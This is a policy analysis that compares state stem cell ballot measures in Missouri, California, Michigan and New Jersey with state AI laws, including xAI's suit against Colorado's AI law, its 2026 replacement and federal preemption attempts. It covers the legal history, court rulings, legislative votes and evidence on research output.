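xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. It objected most strongly to an exception in the law's definition of discrimination for uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." The company argued that the law would force its Grok model to express Colorado's views on race, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated conduct outside Colorado and denied people equal protection.

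The free speech argument is stronger for some uses of Grok than for others. A chatbot's answer to a question about history resembles speech, but a score that a bank uses to deny a loan looks more like ordinary business conduct, which states routinely regulate.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, four months after President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended racial disparities while permitting discrimination that promoted diversity. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), this was the administration's first court action against a state's power to regulate AI.

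On the same day, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary order blocking the law), which xAI had not yet filed. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and it protects every company, not just xAI. Chung issued it without considering whether the law was constitutional.

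### The replacement

Rodriguez and three other legislative leaders sponsored the replacement, SB 26-189. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill reached the Senate on May 1, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and became law on May 14. The table compares the two laws, using xAI's description of the first and the text of the second in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

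| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell business customers about a system's uses, training data and limitations |
| Main duties of businesses using AI | Risk policies and impact assessments | Notify people beforehand; explain an adverse decision within 30 days |
| General chatbots | Covered if people rely on them for important decisions, according to xAI | Excluded if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and the usage policy forbids it |
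| Exception for promoting diversity | Yes | None, because the definition of algorithmic discrimination is gone |
| Chance to correct a violation | Not among the provisions xAI describes | 60 days' notice before the state sues, until 2030, if a cure is possible |
| Starting date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

People who receive an adverse decision can also ask the business to correct errors in their personal data and have a person reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Discrimination remains illegal under older civil rights laws. The new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between the developer and the business that used its system.

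EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggested that these changes might have removed the provisions that some or all of xAI's claims challenged. The Justice Department's claim looks the most vulnerable, since it attacked a duty to prevent discrimination and an exception to that duty, and the new law contains neither. xAI could still argue that the required disclosures compel speech, or that the law reaches too far beyond Colorado. But the company may be able to keep Grok outside the law by not marketing it for hiring or lending and by forbidding customers to use it for either. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* expected both xAI and the department to challenge the new law anyway.

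### Whether the lawsuit caused the rewrite

The main changes to Colorado's law were proposed before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted the proposal. Polis released it in March 2026. It dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, relied on notices instead, and divided liability between developers and users. The draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), has almost the same title as the law that passed and would have replaced the same part of Colorado's statutes. The governor's office said that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the proposal.

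The lawsuit could still have helped the plan to pass. Legislators had failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, and nobody had introduced a bill when xAI sued. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* said the lawsuit reflected a growing concern that legislators would not act in time. Legislators then passed a bill within five weeks. If they had left the old law alone, the state would have had to defend it against the federal government as well as xAI.

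The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation for the timing, though. The session was due to end in the second week of May, so any bill had to pass by then. Brianna Titone, a representative who had co-sponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" on such a complex subject. Legislators had also introduced the 2024 law late in that year's session.

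The court's order also removed some of the pressure on legislators. Until April 27, companies faced enforcement from June 30 if legislators did nothing. After the order, legislators could have put off the rewrite for another year with little immediate harm to the industry, but they still passed it by large majorities.

Federal pressure is harder to rule out as a cause of the revision than the lawsuit. Trump's December 2025 order criticized Colorado's law three months before the March draft, so state officials may have been trying to avoid a federal challenge. But 18 months before that order, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had announced that they wanted to revise the law, and the industry had been asking for changes since the day Polis signed it. Colorado would probably have passed much the same law in 2026 without xAI's lawsuit, which at most made another failure less likely.

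### Stopping a bond sale and stopping a regulation

Suing California was enough to stop its stem cell bonds because the state needed willing lenders. A regulation doesn't depend on lenders, so it takes effect on its starting date unless a judge blocks it or the state agrees to wait. For example, xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In the meantime, xAI has to comply with the law or risk a penalty.

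In Colorado, xAI got its pause because Attorney General Weiser agreed to it. He had publicly criticized the law he would have had to defend, and legislators were already negotiating a replacement, so he gave up little by waiting. An attorney general who believed in a law would have less reason to agree. Lawsuits are therefore a less dependable way to delay AI rules than they were to delay stem cell bonds.

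The Colorado lawsuit has not delayed a law so far either. Legislators replaced SB 24-205 before its June 30 starting date, and they chose the new date, January 1, 2027, themselves. A year before the lawsuit, Polis and Weiser had asked for a delay until January 2027.

The pause could begin to matter in January. Weiser published draft rules for the new law in August 2026 and must adopt final ones by January 1, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction. It had not done so by mid-November, and the case remains open. If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI files on January 28 and the court takes three months to decide, Weiser could never penalize a violation committed before about mid-May. The order sets no deadline for the court's decision, so that period could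 be longer.

Businesses are still preparing for January 1. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described that date as the start of the "compliance era" for automated decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Weiser for at least twelve more months and complained that his promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind him later. The April order does bind Weiser, but a company that relies on it cannot know when its protection will end.

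## What the measures achieved after they passed

Missouri's Amendment 2 has survived its opponents' attempts to repeal it. In December 2025, the Missouri Revisor of Statutes still listed it in the state constitution as section 38(d), with its original date of December 2006. But in June 2007, seven months after the vote, the institute whose founders had paid for the campaign shelved an expansion it had said depended on the amendment.

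A measure survives legally if its text stays in force and officials have to obey it, which anyone can check by looking up the law. It has a practical effect if people do something they would not have done without it. Deciding whether they would have done it anyway takes judgment.

### Missouri's amendment and the Stowers Institute

Opponents kept trying to undo the 2006 vote. In 2007 a Missouri Senate resolution proposed asking voters to repeal section 38(d) and adopt a new section on human cloning. Another group circulated a petition to bar public funding of some stem cell research, but it never reached the 2010 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri No Public Funds for Stem Cell Research Initiative (2010)*. Drug Discovery News' *Stem cell research funding debate hits the states* (2010) reported that Representative Cynthia Davis filed another constitutional proposal in December 2009.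 None of these efforts changed section 38(d).

The sponsors of Missouri's amendment protecting stem cell research told Gross (2007) of the Associated Press that the Stowers Institute, Washington University and the University of Missouri all had embryonic stem cell projects by July 2007. Stowers researchers were trying to grow the cell types that make up the spine to study scoliosis. But Missouri had never banned such work, so it would have been legal that year even if the amendment had failed.

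The institute suspended a $300 million expansion in Kansas City and moved about $850 million of its endowment from Missouri nonprofit corporations to a new one in Delaware, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Stowers Institute halts expansion plans, but buys more land*. Its general counsel, David Welte, compared the transfer to an investor spreading risk. The institute had also bought 100 acres in Kansas City, which it said it would develop if the politics improved.

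The institute's president, Bill Neaves, blamed the legislature, saying that embryonic stem cell researchers were reluctant to come because of "the persistent negative political climate in Jefferson City," the state capital. Kevin Eggan of the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, who had considered moving his laboratory to Missouri, told Gross that he could not go to a place where his work might become illegal. The amendment already stopped legislators from outlawing that work, but its opponents were planning to put the question to voters again in 2008. Because a slim majority could repeal the amendment, it offered limited security to scientists deciding where to spend the next decade.

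State senator Matt Bartle, who wanted the amendment repealed, accused the institute of going back on its word. "They told the people that they would build it," he said in Weiss's KCUR radio report, *Stowers Stem Cell Research on Hold*. The institute had a motive to blame politics, since the loss of a $300 million project put pressure on legislators. It also had trouble recruiting for other reasons. The Beacon, a Kansas City news site, recounts that in 1999 people warned Robb Krumlauf, the institute's first scientific director, that moving there would end his career in science. But Kansas City's distance from the main research centers cannot by itself explain the reversal, because the institute had planned to expand despite it. The difference in 2007 was that the vote had failed to settle the dispute.

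The economy does not explain the original decision well, because that decision came before the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis may help explain why the institute did not revive the project, since the institute's endowment came from the Stowerses' mutual fund company.

The institute did well in other fields. By November 2025 it had 500 employees and 19 laboratories, with another due to open. The Beacon describes research on flatworms, apple snails, sea anemones and zebrafish. To attract scientists, the institute's president now offers the prospect of up to 21 years of uninterrupted funding. The institute opened a satellite laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, more than 15 years after shelving its expansion.

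### Why Missouri legislators had a reason to fund nothing

Amendment 2 made other medical research in Missouri harder to fund. In 2003 legislators had created a Life Sciences Research Trust Fund to receive a quarter of the state's money from a settlement with tobacco companies. The law barred the fund from paying for abortion services, human cloning or research on tissue from an "unborn child," so legislators who opposed embryo research could support it.

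The amendment put the restriction in doubt by prohibiting state laws that discourage permitted stem cell research. Its clause on public funds also barred the state from refusing a university a heart research grant because of the university's stem cell work, and that grant might free some of the university's own money for stem cells. To be safe, a legislator who wanted no part in embryo research therefore had to fund only subjects far removed from human cells or fund nothing.

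The table shows what legislators did. The first two rows come from SSTI, a nonprofit that follows state science policy, and the third comes from the St. Louis Beacon's *Stem cell research opponents lose first court test but will try again* (2008). The last comes from the Missouri Supreme Court's opinion in *Missouri Roundtable for Life, Inc. v. State of Missouri*, available on FindLaw.

| Year | Money | Permitted uses | What happened |
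|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.5 million | Life science research | Legislators diverted it to other purposes |
| 2007 | $13.4 million, one time only | Animal health and nutrition, plant science, renewable energy | Legislators approved it |
| 2008 | $21 million | Animal and plant science, medical devices, diagnostics, imaging and similar fields | Opponents of stem cell research sued |
| 2011 | A new science and innovation fund | Support for science and technology businesses | The court struck it down in 2013 |

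Legislators diverted the $37.5 million before Missourians voted on the amendment, so their reluctance predated it. But the amendment weakened the compromise that might have overcome that reluctance. The 2008 list shows that legislators were willing to fund some human medicine again, as long as they could name fields that did not involve embryos.

Legislators also withdrew money for a $150 million research center at the University of Missouri, Gross reported. To challenge the withdrawal under the amendment, the university would have had to prove in court that the same legislators who set its budget had a punitive motive.

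The 2008 lawsuit turned the amendment against the grants. Ed Martin, a former chief of staff to Governor Blunt, represented Missouri Roundtable for Life, a group opposed to stem cell research. His argument had three steps:

- The amendment overrode the 2003 restriction on what the fund could pay for.
- The 2003 law provided that if any part of it was invalid, every appropriation under it was invalid too.
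- The state therefore could not spend any of the $21 million, even on plants.

The state replied that none of the money would go to prohibited research. That addressed the fear of paying for embryo research, but the legal argument depended on whether the restriction was valid. In July, one judge refused to freeze the money. In December another, Richard Callahan, said that Amendment 2 probably created problems for the grants law, according to the Associated Press' *Cloning ban law likely not legal, trial judge says* (2008). People who had fought the amendment were now arguing that it barred the state from funding any life science.

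Roundtable sued again over the 2011 fund, together with Missouri Right to Life and others. Legislators had passed the fund only after adding a clause that delayed it until a separate overhaul of tax credits became law. The overhaul failed, but Governor Jay Nixon's administration began to carry out the law in 2012 anyway, according to SSTI. In March 2013 the Missouri Supreme Court held that the clause brought a second subject into the bill, which the state constitution forbids. The judges could not delete only the clause, because every version without it had failed to pass, so Missouri's science businesses lost the whole fund. The ruling was based on an ordinary drafting mistake and did not depend on Amendment 2 or mention stem cells.

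### What California's money bought

Unlike Missouri's measure, California's provided funding that legislators could not withhold. CIRM had awarded nearly $3 billion in grants by the time it was running out of money, according to Hou in *Stem Cell Funding Agency CIRM Is Nearly Out of Funds*. Some of the money paid for buildings, including a stem cell research center at Stanford.

CIRM has supported more than 100 clinical trials, by its own count in a budget announcement (CIRM, 2026). In March 2026, federal regulators approved a CIRM-funded therapy for the first time, as CIRM (2026) announced after a board meeting. The therapy treats leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I, a very rare inherited disorder that leaves children vulnerable to severe infections. It adds a working gene to the patient's own blood stem cells, so it uses no embryos.

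One approved treatment in more than 21 years falls well short of what the 2004 campaign led voters to expect. Supporters commissioned a study that forecast the state would gain $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion, partly from lower health care costs. A treatment for such a rare disease cannot save California billions of dollars. But new kinds of therapy take a long time to develop, and trials now under way may produce more approvals. It is also hard to know how many of those trials would have received funding elsewhere.

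Outside reviewers worried more about who controlled the grants than about the quality of the science. In 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, recommended that most of CIRM's board members be independent of the institutions it funded. Conflicts of interest still affect the board's decisions. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that only 11 of the 35 board members could vote on a $12 million application from Stanford in September 2026.

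The application was for a trial of a prenatal treatment for Fanconi anemia, a rare disease that causes organ defects and cancers. Scientific reviewers had scored it 90 out of 100, and the board had rarely overturned a favorable review. CIRM's staff still recommended rejecting it, because few patients could enroll and the agency might not bring the treatment close enough to the market for others to take over. The board agreed, nine to one with one abstention. Some scientists had already complained that CIRM was putting new priorities ahead of good science, according to Jensen's *A California Question* (2026). The staff's position is defensible for an agency with limited money, but it gives less weight to the expert reviews that were meant to keep politics and favoritism out of the awards.

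### Why Californians voted for more

Californians narrowly approved Proposition 14 in November 2020, with support eight points lower than for the 2004 measure. The state will repay the additional $5.5 billion it borrows, with interest, over 30 years, according to BioEdge's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine gets a second lease on life*.

The case for state money was weaker the second time. In 2004 Californians could see state funding as a replacement for money that President Bush had withheld, but federal grants for newer stem cell lines had been available since 2009. CIRM could not yet point to an approved therapy, and the vote took place during a pandemic that had damaged the economy. But CIRM already existed, and rejecting Proposition 14 would have cut off new grants to laboratories and patients that relied on them, whereas New Jersey's voters in 2007 had refused money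 for a program that had barely begun. These are plausible reasons for the narrow result, but nobody can say how many votes each one moved.

CIRM has been slow to spend the Proposition 14 money. Citizen Portal's *CIRM presents FY24–25 results and wins approval for $505 million research budget* (2025), a computer-generated summary of a state oversight meeting, reports that CIRM had committed 53% of the $7.7 billion available for research under both measures. Proposition 14 supplied $4.9 billion. If CIRM had already committed all the Proposition 71 money in that total, it had committed only about a quarter of the Proposition 14 research money in five years. In 2024–25 it fell about a third short of its research budget, and members of the oversight committee complained that such shortfalls weakened public confidence. CIRM attributed the shortfall mainly to the wildfires of early 2025.

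The pace should now increase, because in June 2026 the board approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, the largest in CIRM's history. If it commits that much every year, the money will last until about 2031. The board's chair, Vito Imbasciani, is stepping down, according to CIRM's *News and Events*.

### Michigan and New Jersey

Michigan's amendment survived its dispute over counting embryos, and it changed what scientists could legally do. University of Michigan researchers announced their first stem cell line from a discarded embryo in 2011. Michigan offers better evidence of a practical effect than Missouri because its measure removed an existing ban, while Missouri's guarded against a possible one.

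Without the bonds, New Jersey's research remained legal but had no lasting source of money, much as in Missouri. New Jersey did award some grants, but its program later ended.

### Whether state policies moved scientists

*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine 2006) provided the first good evidence on scientists' plans to move. Aaron Levine surveyed 365 stem cell scientists in the fall of 2005 and 1,029 other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among those who ran their own laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% in the other fields.

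Levine then tried to separate the effect of state policy from those of age, tenure and other influences. Working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Permissive policies appeared to lower it, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The result supports one premise of the Missouri campaign, that the threat of a ban drives scientists away, but gives less support to the hope that permissive policies will keep them.

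Money ranked fairly low among the scientists' reasons to move. About 37% of laboratory heads named the strength of their collaborator network as the most important factor, and 15% named state funding. The importance of collaborators favored California and Massachusetts, which already had many stem cell researchers, over Missouri. But a large enough program could make a state more attractive. Levine asked scientists elsewhere to rate their interest in working in New Jersey, and the average was 3.0 out of ten without a proposed $380 million state program and 6.9 with it. New Jersey's voters rejected a bond measure of similar size two years later.

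These answers describe intentions, and researchers who hoped for state money had a reason to say it would attract them. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers. The California Stem Cell Report (2006), citing another of Levine's papers, noted that the scientists' job offers came disproportionately from permissive states and countries, which is some evidence of real demand. Levine later found, in *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012), that permissive policies strongly predicted where stem cell scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. But moves to California rose for only a year or two after the 2004 vote before returning to normal, and the predicted surge did not happen.

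### Whether state money produced more research

Publications give a better measure of what scientists did. Hillary Alberta, Levine and colleagues examined four states with their own stem cell programs, according to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*. They compared each state's share of American stem cell papers with its share of papers in fields such as cancer, where the state had no special program.

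In 2012 and 2013, 42% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had at least one author in California, compared with 18% of cancer papers. More than half of the Californian stem cell papers acknowledged state money. Connecticut also did better in stem cells than in other fields, and about 67% of its stem cell papers acknowledged state money. Maryland and New York did no better in stem cells than in other fields, and only about 3% of their stem cell papers acknowledged the state programs. The states that paid for more of the research gained more of it, as one would expect if the money made the difference.

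The gap between 42% and 18% still overstates California's gain, because the state already led the field before CIRM made any grants. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and grouped the states by when they began to fund the research. Output followed similar trends in all the groups until about 2007. It then rose sharply in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did, a group that includes Missouri and Michigan.

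Two details complicate this result. The trends separated in the same year that CIRM approved its first large set of embryonic stem cell grants, and research usually takes longer than that to be published. The early group also includes Massachusetts, which produced 12% of the American papers. Levine reported in October 2006 that Massachusetts had passed a law to encourage the research but was not funding it. So some of the growth that Vakili and colleagues associate with state money must have had other causes, such as private gifts or the strength of Harvard and nearby institutions.

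The country as a whole did not clearly fall behind under Bush's funding limits. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, about the same as their share in a comparable area of genetics. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell…* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share grew from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, though the 22% figure rests on very few papers because the field had barely begun. Furman, Murray and Stern found that the limits had an effect that weakened in later years. Research on making new stem cell lines, which the limits discouraged most, did somewhat worse than the rest.

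State programs therefore probably influenced where in the United States the research took place more than how much was done. California's gain may partly have been other states' loss. States also didn't need a ballot measure to get this benefit, since Connecticut's legislators created their $100 million program by passing a law.

### Induced stem cells and the end of Bush's limits

President Obama's 2009 order gave researchers another source of money, which made CIRM less essential. It did much less to replace the protections in Missouri and Michigan, because a federal grant does not protect a scientist from prosecution under state law. A state ban would have been just as damaging after 2009 as before.

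Induced pluripotent stem cells had the opposite effect. They offered an alternative to SCNT, so fewer scientists needed the protection and legislators had less to gain from attacking it. Funding also moved toward the new cells, though unevenly. *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010) reports that Connecticut spent 97% of its grants on embryonic stem cell research and California 75%, but New Jersey and New York spent 21%. It suggests that newer programs such as New York's may have favored induced cells. By March 2026 CIRM was paying for a trial of an eye treatment grown from patients' own induced cells.

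Neither change can explain Missouri's early disappointments. The Stowers Institute suspended its expansion five months before anyone announced induced stem cells made from human tissue, and almost two years before Obama's order. Similar results in mice had encouraged opponents that June, but Neaves still called embryonic stem cell research the most promising field in biomedical science.

State policy could matter more again if NIH stopped funding embryonic stem cell research, as some members of Congress want. Scientists in California could still apply to CIRM, while those in Missouri would keep their constitutional right to do the work but would have to find private money.

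### Enforcing state AI laws

Of the three state laws on frontier AI developers, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The reports are confidential, and the office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027, so the public has had little way to judge how well the reporting works. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act from January, and the attorney general will bring any lawsuits.

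A published safety framework is weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the law required them. Stronger evidence would be a company reporting an incident it would otherwise have kept private, or repeating its safety tests because the attorney general questioned them.

Missouri's experience suggests one way such laws could fail without being repealed. SB 53 does not give its enforcers protected funding like CIRM's, so a future legislature could leave the law in place but refuse to fund staff who understand how developers test their models. The attorney general could still sue a company that published no framework, but would struggle to show that a company had not followed the one it published.

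Illinois's independent audits and the family lawsuits that Adam's Law allows depend less on a state's budget. But an auditor may hesitate to displease the company that pays it, and a family can sue only after a child has been harmed.

A state could instead guarantee funding for its AI regulators, as Proposition 71 did for CIRM, but it would then have CIRM's problem of finding experts without a stake in the decisions. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, or own shares in one. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would help, but the vote on Stanford's application shows that such rules can leave the decision to a small minority of a board.

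Moving to another state would also help an AI company less than it helped stem cell scientists. A biologist who left Missouri no longer had to worry about its legislature, but a developer that moved its offices out of California would still want to sell its models there. State AI laws can apply to companies based elsewhere, and xAI complained that Colorado's does. A company that dislikes these laws therefore has more to gain from persuading Congress to override them than from leaving.

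## Whether Congress overrides the states

Congress could override any of the state AI laws described so far by passing a statute. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July, and no narrower version had become law by early December 2026. Congress had similarly failed to ban the cloning of children between 2001 and 2007, when nearly all its members wanted a ban but could not agree on a law.

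### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives valid federal law priority over state law. Lawyers call the displacement of a state law preemption, and it takes three forms:

- Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, bars state claims that are inconsistent with it. In 2025 a federal judge relied on it to block a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes.
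- Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that judges conclude it left no room for the states. The radiation safety of nuclear plants is an example. California's 1976 limits on new reactors survived only because the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state's reasons were economic.
- Conflict preemption occurs when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

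Field and conflict preemption depend on what Congress has enacted, so they pose little threat to state AI laws while there is no general federal AI statute.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents within seven days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, developers would have seven days everywhere, including in New York.

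A president cannot preempt a state statute with an executive order, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and an order just tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that President Trump had blocked state AI laws when he had only signed an order. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but a judge decides the case. A president can also ask an agency for regulations, which preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that authority.

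States face a separate limit even when Congress does nothing. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned California's Proposition 12, a ballot initiative that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere, and a majority let the measure stand.

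A state AI law covering products offered to the state's residents therefore has a good chance of surviving a Commerce Clause challenge. California's SB 53 is more vulnerable where it requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally. A company that trained such a model in Texas and never offered it to anyone could argue that California was regulating conduct entirely outside its borders.

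### Why Congress passed no cloning law

Congress has no general power to ban what it considers wrong, so sponsors of a national cloning ban relied on the Constitution's Commerce Clause. Korobkin (2007), in the law review article *Stem Cell Research and the Cloning Wars*, asked whether that basis would have held up in court. The Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995 and part of a law on violence against women in 2000, because it considered neither subject economic. But in 2005 it upheld federal power over marijuana that Californians grew at home for medical use, which state law allowed. The justices reasoned that homegrown marijuana, taken together, could enter the interstate market that Congress was trying to eliminate.

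Cloned embryos could end up in interstate trade in the same way, so Korobkin expected the Court to uphold a ban. He still thought Congress should leave the question to the states, because the bill's purpose was moral and its connection to commerce was slight.

Congress had the power to act if Korobkin was right, and the House voted on a ban three times. The 2001 figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service (2002) and Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001). The 2003 figures come from Voteview's *108th Congress > House > Vote 38* (2003) and ProPublica's *House Vote 37*. The last row comes from UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007).

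| Date | Proposal | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2001 | Substitute banning only reproductive cloning | Failed, 178–249 |
| July 31, 2001 | Ban on all human cloning (H.R. 2505) | Passed, 265–162 |
| February 27, 2003 | Substitute banning only reproductive cloning | Failed, 174–231 |
| February 27, 2003 | Ban on all human cloning (H.R. 534) | Passed, 241–155 |
| June 6, 2007 | Ban on reproductive cloning only (H.R. 2560) | Failed, 204–213, with two-thirds needed |

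The full ban made it a crime to create a cloned embryo, while the narrower ban made it a crime to put one in a uterus. Missourians fought over the same difference in 2006. The 2003 vote on the narrower ban split mostly along party lines, with 151 Democrats and 23 Republicans in favor and 195 Republicans and 35 Democrats against.

Neither cloning ban could pass the Senate, where ending debate on a disputed bill usually takes 60 votes. In June 2002 senators were about evenly divided between the House's full ban, sponsored by Sam Brownback and Mary Landrieu, and a ban on reproductive cloning from Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein. Around a dozen were undecided, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning*, an article from the National Right to Life movement, acknowledged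 at the time that neither side had 60 votes.

The party leaders could not agree on the order of the votes. Majority Leader Tom Daschle, who supported research cloning, wanted senators to vote on the full ban first. Brownback refused because he feared that if the full ban failed, his supporters would turn to the narrower ban rather than pass nothing. The Senate voted on neither bill. It never considered the 2003 House bill either, according to *Cloning*, a National Institutes of Health legislative summary.

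By 2005, advocates of stem cell research had the same worry. The Los Angeles Times' *State Fights Federal Bill on Cloning* reported that they feared Republican leaders would bring up only Brownback's bill, and that senators who felt obliged to vote for some ban would pass it. The usual explanation, that each camp preferred no law to the other camp's law, therefore fits the leaders better than the members, because some senators in the middle would apparently have accepted either ban. Each camp's leaders kept those senators from having to choose under conditions that favored the other camp.

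Opponents of research cloning considered the partial ban in a 2007 bill worse than no ban. The bill allowed scientists to create cloned embryos but prohibited anyone from implanting them. Representative Joe Pitts objected that this made it "a criminal act to let the cloned embryos survive," according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2007* (2007). Representative Dave Weldon, who had sponsored the full bans, told UPI that in this case "half a loaf is worse." According to the *Statement of Administration Policy* (Bush, 2007), the president's advisers were ready to recommend a veto.

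Diana DeGette, the bill's sponsor, replied that it authorized nothing. She was right about its legal effect, since no federal law prohibited research cloning. But her opponents also had a tactical reason to vote no. The strongest argument for the full ban was that it would stop the birth of cloned children, which almost everyone wanted. Once a narrower law had done that, opponents would have had to win votes for a research ban on its own.

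They had a better objection to the substitutes that the House rejected in 2001 and 2003. Representative Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote both, and both would have preempted state law. The *Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003) would have displaced any later state rule on human SCNT "different than, or in addition to" its own ban and its registration rule for scientists. It also expressly displaced new state bans on SCNT research. Laws already in force would have survived, so Michigan could have kept its 1998 ban, but no other state could have copied it.

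Greenwood's bill thus set a federal ceiling on state restrictions that would have protected researchers. If it had passed, Missouri legislators could not have outlawed SCNT, and the Stowerses would have had much less reason to pay for Amendment 2. The bill's ban on reproductive cloning was to expire after ten years, but the expiration clause, read literally, applied only to that ban, so the protection for research might have outlasted it.

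### What a federal ban would have done to Missouri's amendment

Missouri's Amendment 2, as the Missouri Secretary of State published it, protected only research "permitted under federal law." If Congress had passed the full cloning ban that Weldon reintroduced in 2005, the amendment would have stopped protecting SCNT the day the ban took effect. It would still have protected taking stem cells from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, because the bill dealt only with cloning.

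Weldon's bill would also have denied patients some treatments. According to the Congressional Research Service, it banned importing any product derived from a cloned embryo. A treatment developed by SCNT in Britain would have been illegal to import, and Missouri's guarantee of access would not have helped, because it covered only treatments that federal law allowed.

Even without the words "permitted under federal law," a federal ban on SCNT would have applied in Missouri, because a state constitution cannot override federal criminal law. The words mattered mainly because they would have let Missouri legislators add their own ban if Congress passed one. Without them, only federal prosecutors could have charged a scientist.

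California's researchers were just as vulnerable. In 2005 Governor Schwarzenegger and Senator Feinstein jointly denounced the Senate's version, under which a scientist could have faced ten years in prison and a fine of at least $1 million. They warned that it would gut the agency Californians had created the year before. Feinstein argued that "the people have spoken," but a vote of Californians could not bind Congress. Likewise, Montana's right to compute would not exempt a company there from a federal limit on training very large models.

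### Federal attempts to preempt state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, and it would not have replaced those laws with federal rules. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter, had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose.

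A moratorium without federal rules might also have been unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate. A preemptive law has to regulate private parties by giving them rights or duties. In its version, the Senate tried to avoid the problem by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money.

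By November, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They did not find one, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The attorney general had to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.

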